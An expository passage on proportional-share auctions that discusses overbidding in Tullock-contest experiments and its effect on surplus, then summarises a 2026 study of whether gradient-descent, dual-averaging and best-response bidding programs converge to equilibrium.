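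### Contests and overbidding

The closest experiments to proportional bidding are on Tullock contests, where people spend money or effort to win a prize and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. A contestant who cares only about the average outcome has the same payoff as a user with a linear valuation who bids for a share of a fixed supply.

People in these experiments spend more than the equilibrium predicts. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) calls this a robust result, which Millner and Pratt first reported in 1989 and many others have replicated. Even moderate overspending is expensive. If four people compete for a prize of \$1, each spends about 19 cents in equilibrium, for a total of 75 cents. If each spends a third more, the total reaches \$1 and their average profit is zero.

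In a contest for political favours, the extra spending may be pure waste. Under proportional bidding it goes to the supplier, so it counts as a loss only if it changes who gets the resource. If every user multiplies its bid by the same factor, the shares stay the same and so does the surplus. In the worst two-user game for proportional bidding, the users value a unit at 1 and 0.414. This is what happens if they bid too much:

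| | First user's share | Supplier's revenue | First user's payoff | Second user's payoff | Surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equilibrium bids | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.036 | 0.828 |
| Both bid 50% more | 0.707 | 0.439 | 0.396 | −0.007 | 0.828 |
| Only the first doubles its bid | 0.828 | 0.500 | 0.414 | −0.015 | 0.899 |
| Only the second doubles its bid | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.340 | 0.016 | 0.735 |

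If the user who values the resource more overbids, the surplus rises, because that user bids too little at equilibrium. If the other user overbids, the surplus can fall below the guarantee of $3/4$, which applies only to equilibrium bids. The effect of overbidding on the surplus therefore depends on who overbids, which we can't infer from average spending. We can't learn the effect from contests for a cash prize either, because the prize is worth the same to everyone, so the surplus doesn't depend on who wins.

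(People may also bid differently for a chance at a whole prize than for a certain share of a resource, so the amount of overbidding may not carry over.)

### Programs that learn to bid

A program that bids for network capacity can adjust its bid thousands of times. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such programs reach the equilibrium when each is given its own valuation but only the total of the others' past bids.

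They focus on logarithmic valuations, $U_i(x) = a_i \ln x$ plus a constant. These arise when mobile operators compete for bandwidth and each wants to balance speed and fairness among its own customers. The number $a_i$ is then the number of customers. Every bid must lie between a small positive minimum and the user's budget. The study compares three main rules:

- **Gradient descent** moves the bid a small step in the direction that would have raised the last round's payoff.
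- **Dual averaging** adds up these directions over all past rounds and sets the bid in proportion to the sum.
- **Best response** chooses the bid that would have been best against the others' last bids.

With suitable step sizes, gradient descent and dual averaging are no-regret rules. The guarantee of one half from the section on uncertainty therefore applies to the surplus they achieve with non-negative concave valuations, whether or not the bids settle. Best response has no such guarantee in general, but it is the easiest rule to follow by hand. If the others' bids add up to $s$, the best bid $z$ satisfies $z^2 + sz = a_i s$, so

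$$z = \frac{-s + \sqrt{s^2 + 4a_i s}}{2}.$$

If two users with $a_i = 100$ both start by bidding 10, their next bids are about 27, 40, 46, 49 and 50, approaching the equilibrium of 50. Near the equilibrium, each round removes about two thirds of the remaining error. With $n$ identical users, an error shared by all of them shrinks to about $1/(n+1)$ of its size each round, so larger groups settle faster. In the token game, however, larger groups overshoot more, because each person's best response falls by half a token for every token the others add.

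Ben Mazziane and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for logarithmic valuations, and that the bids converge to it in the following cases:

- All users follow gradient descent, and their steps shrink at a suitable rate. The steps must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Users may scale their steps differently.
- All users follow best response, and the minimum bid is high enough. The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage in each round.

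Under dual averaging with fixed steps, a measure of the average distance from equilibrium provably shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. A variant that gives less weight to later rounds also converges.

They then simulate up to 20 users over 3,000 rounds. With identical users, the bids come extremely close to the equilibrium after this many rounds:

| Learning rule | 2 users | 10 users | 20 users |
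|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best response | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient descent, shrinking steps | 37 | 19 | 20 |
| Gradient descent, fixed steps | 122 | 240 | 252 |
| Dual averaging, fixed steps | 195 | 311 | 330 |
| Dual averaging, shrinking steps | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

Users who follow the last rule still earn nearly the equilibrium payoff, because small bidding errors hardly affect payoffs. When users have different valuations, best response remains fast, but gradient descent with shrinking steps can become very slow. In one setting with 20 users, it takes 1,811 rounds instead of 20.

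The simulations fall outside the theorems' conditions in two ways. The shrinking steps are proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, so they shrink too slowly for the gradient descent theorem to apply. With values of $a_i$ up to 100, the best-response theorem requires a minimum bid of roughly 12 to 16 for these group sizes, while the simulations use 1. The bids converged anyway, so convergence probably requires weaker conditions than the theorems assume.

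Bids converge less reliably when users follow different rules. When nine out of ten users follow best response and one follows gradient descent or dual averaging, that user's bids keep oscillating and its payoff repeatedly drops. Bids also oscillate when gradient descent and dual averaging are mixed nine to one, whichever rule has the majority. In more even mixtures, and when only one user in ten follows best response, the bids seem to settle, but apparently not at the equilibrium. This is odd for gradient descent, which stops changing a bid only when no small change would help. If every bid had really stopped, the bids would form an equilibrium, so some were probably still moving slowly or in a small cycle. On a scale from 0 to 1, average payoffs stay between 0.64 and 0.67 in every mixture, close to the equilibrium value of about 0.655.

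Ben Mazziane and colleagues leave to future work a theory of mixed rules, other families of valuations, and users who bid for several resources. For linear valuations, they cite earlier proofs that users' average payoffs approach the equilibrium payoffs if everyone follows a no-regret rule, and that the bids themselves converge under some specific rules. These proofs cover only the long run, and the simulated bidders in the previous section, who also had linear valuations, were still far from equilibrium in some games.

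Reaching the equilibrium also doesn't guarantee three quarters of the maximum surplus here, because that bound requires $U_i(0) \ge 0$ and a logarithmic valuation falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. With $a_1 = 100$ and $a_2 = 50$, for example, the optimum gives the first user two thirds of the resource, but learning leads to an equilibrium in which that user gets only 59%.
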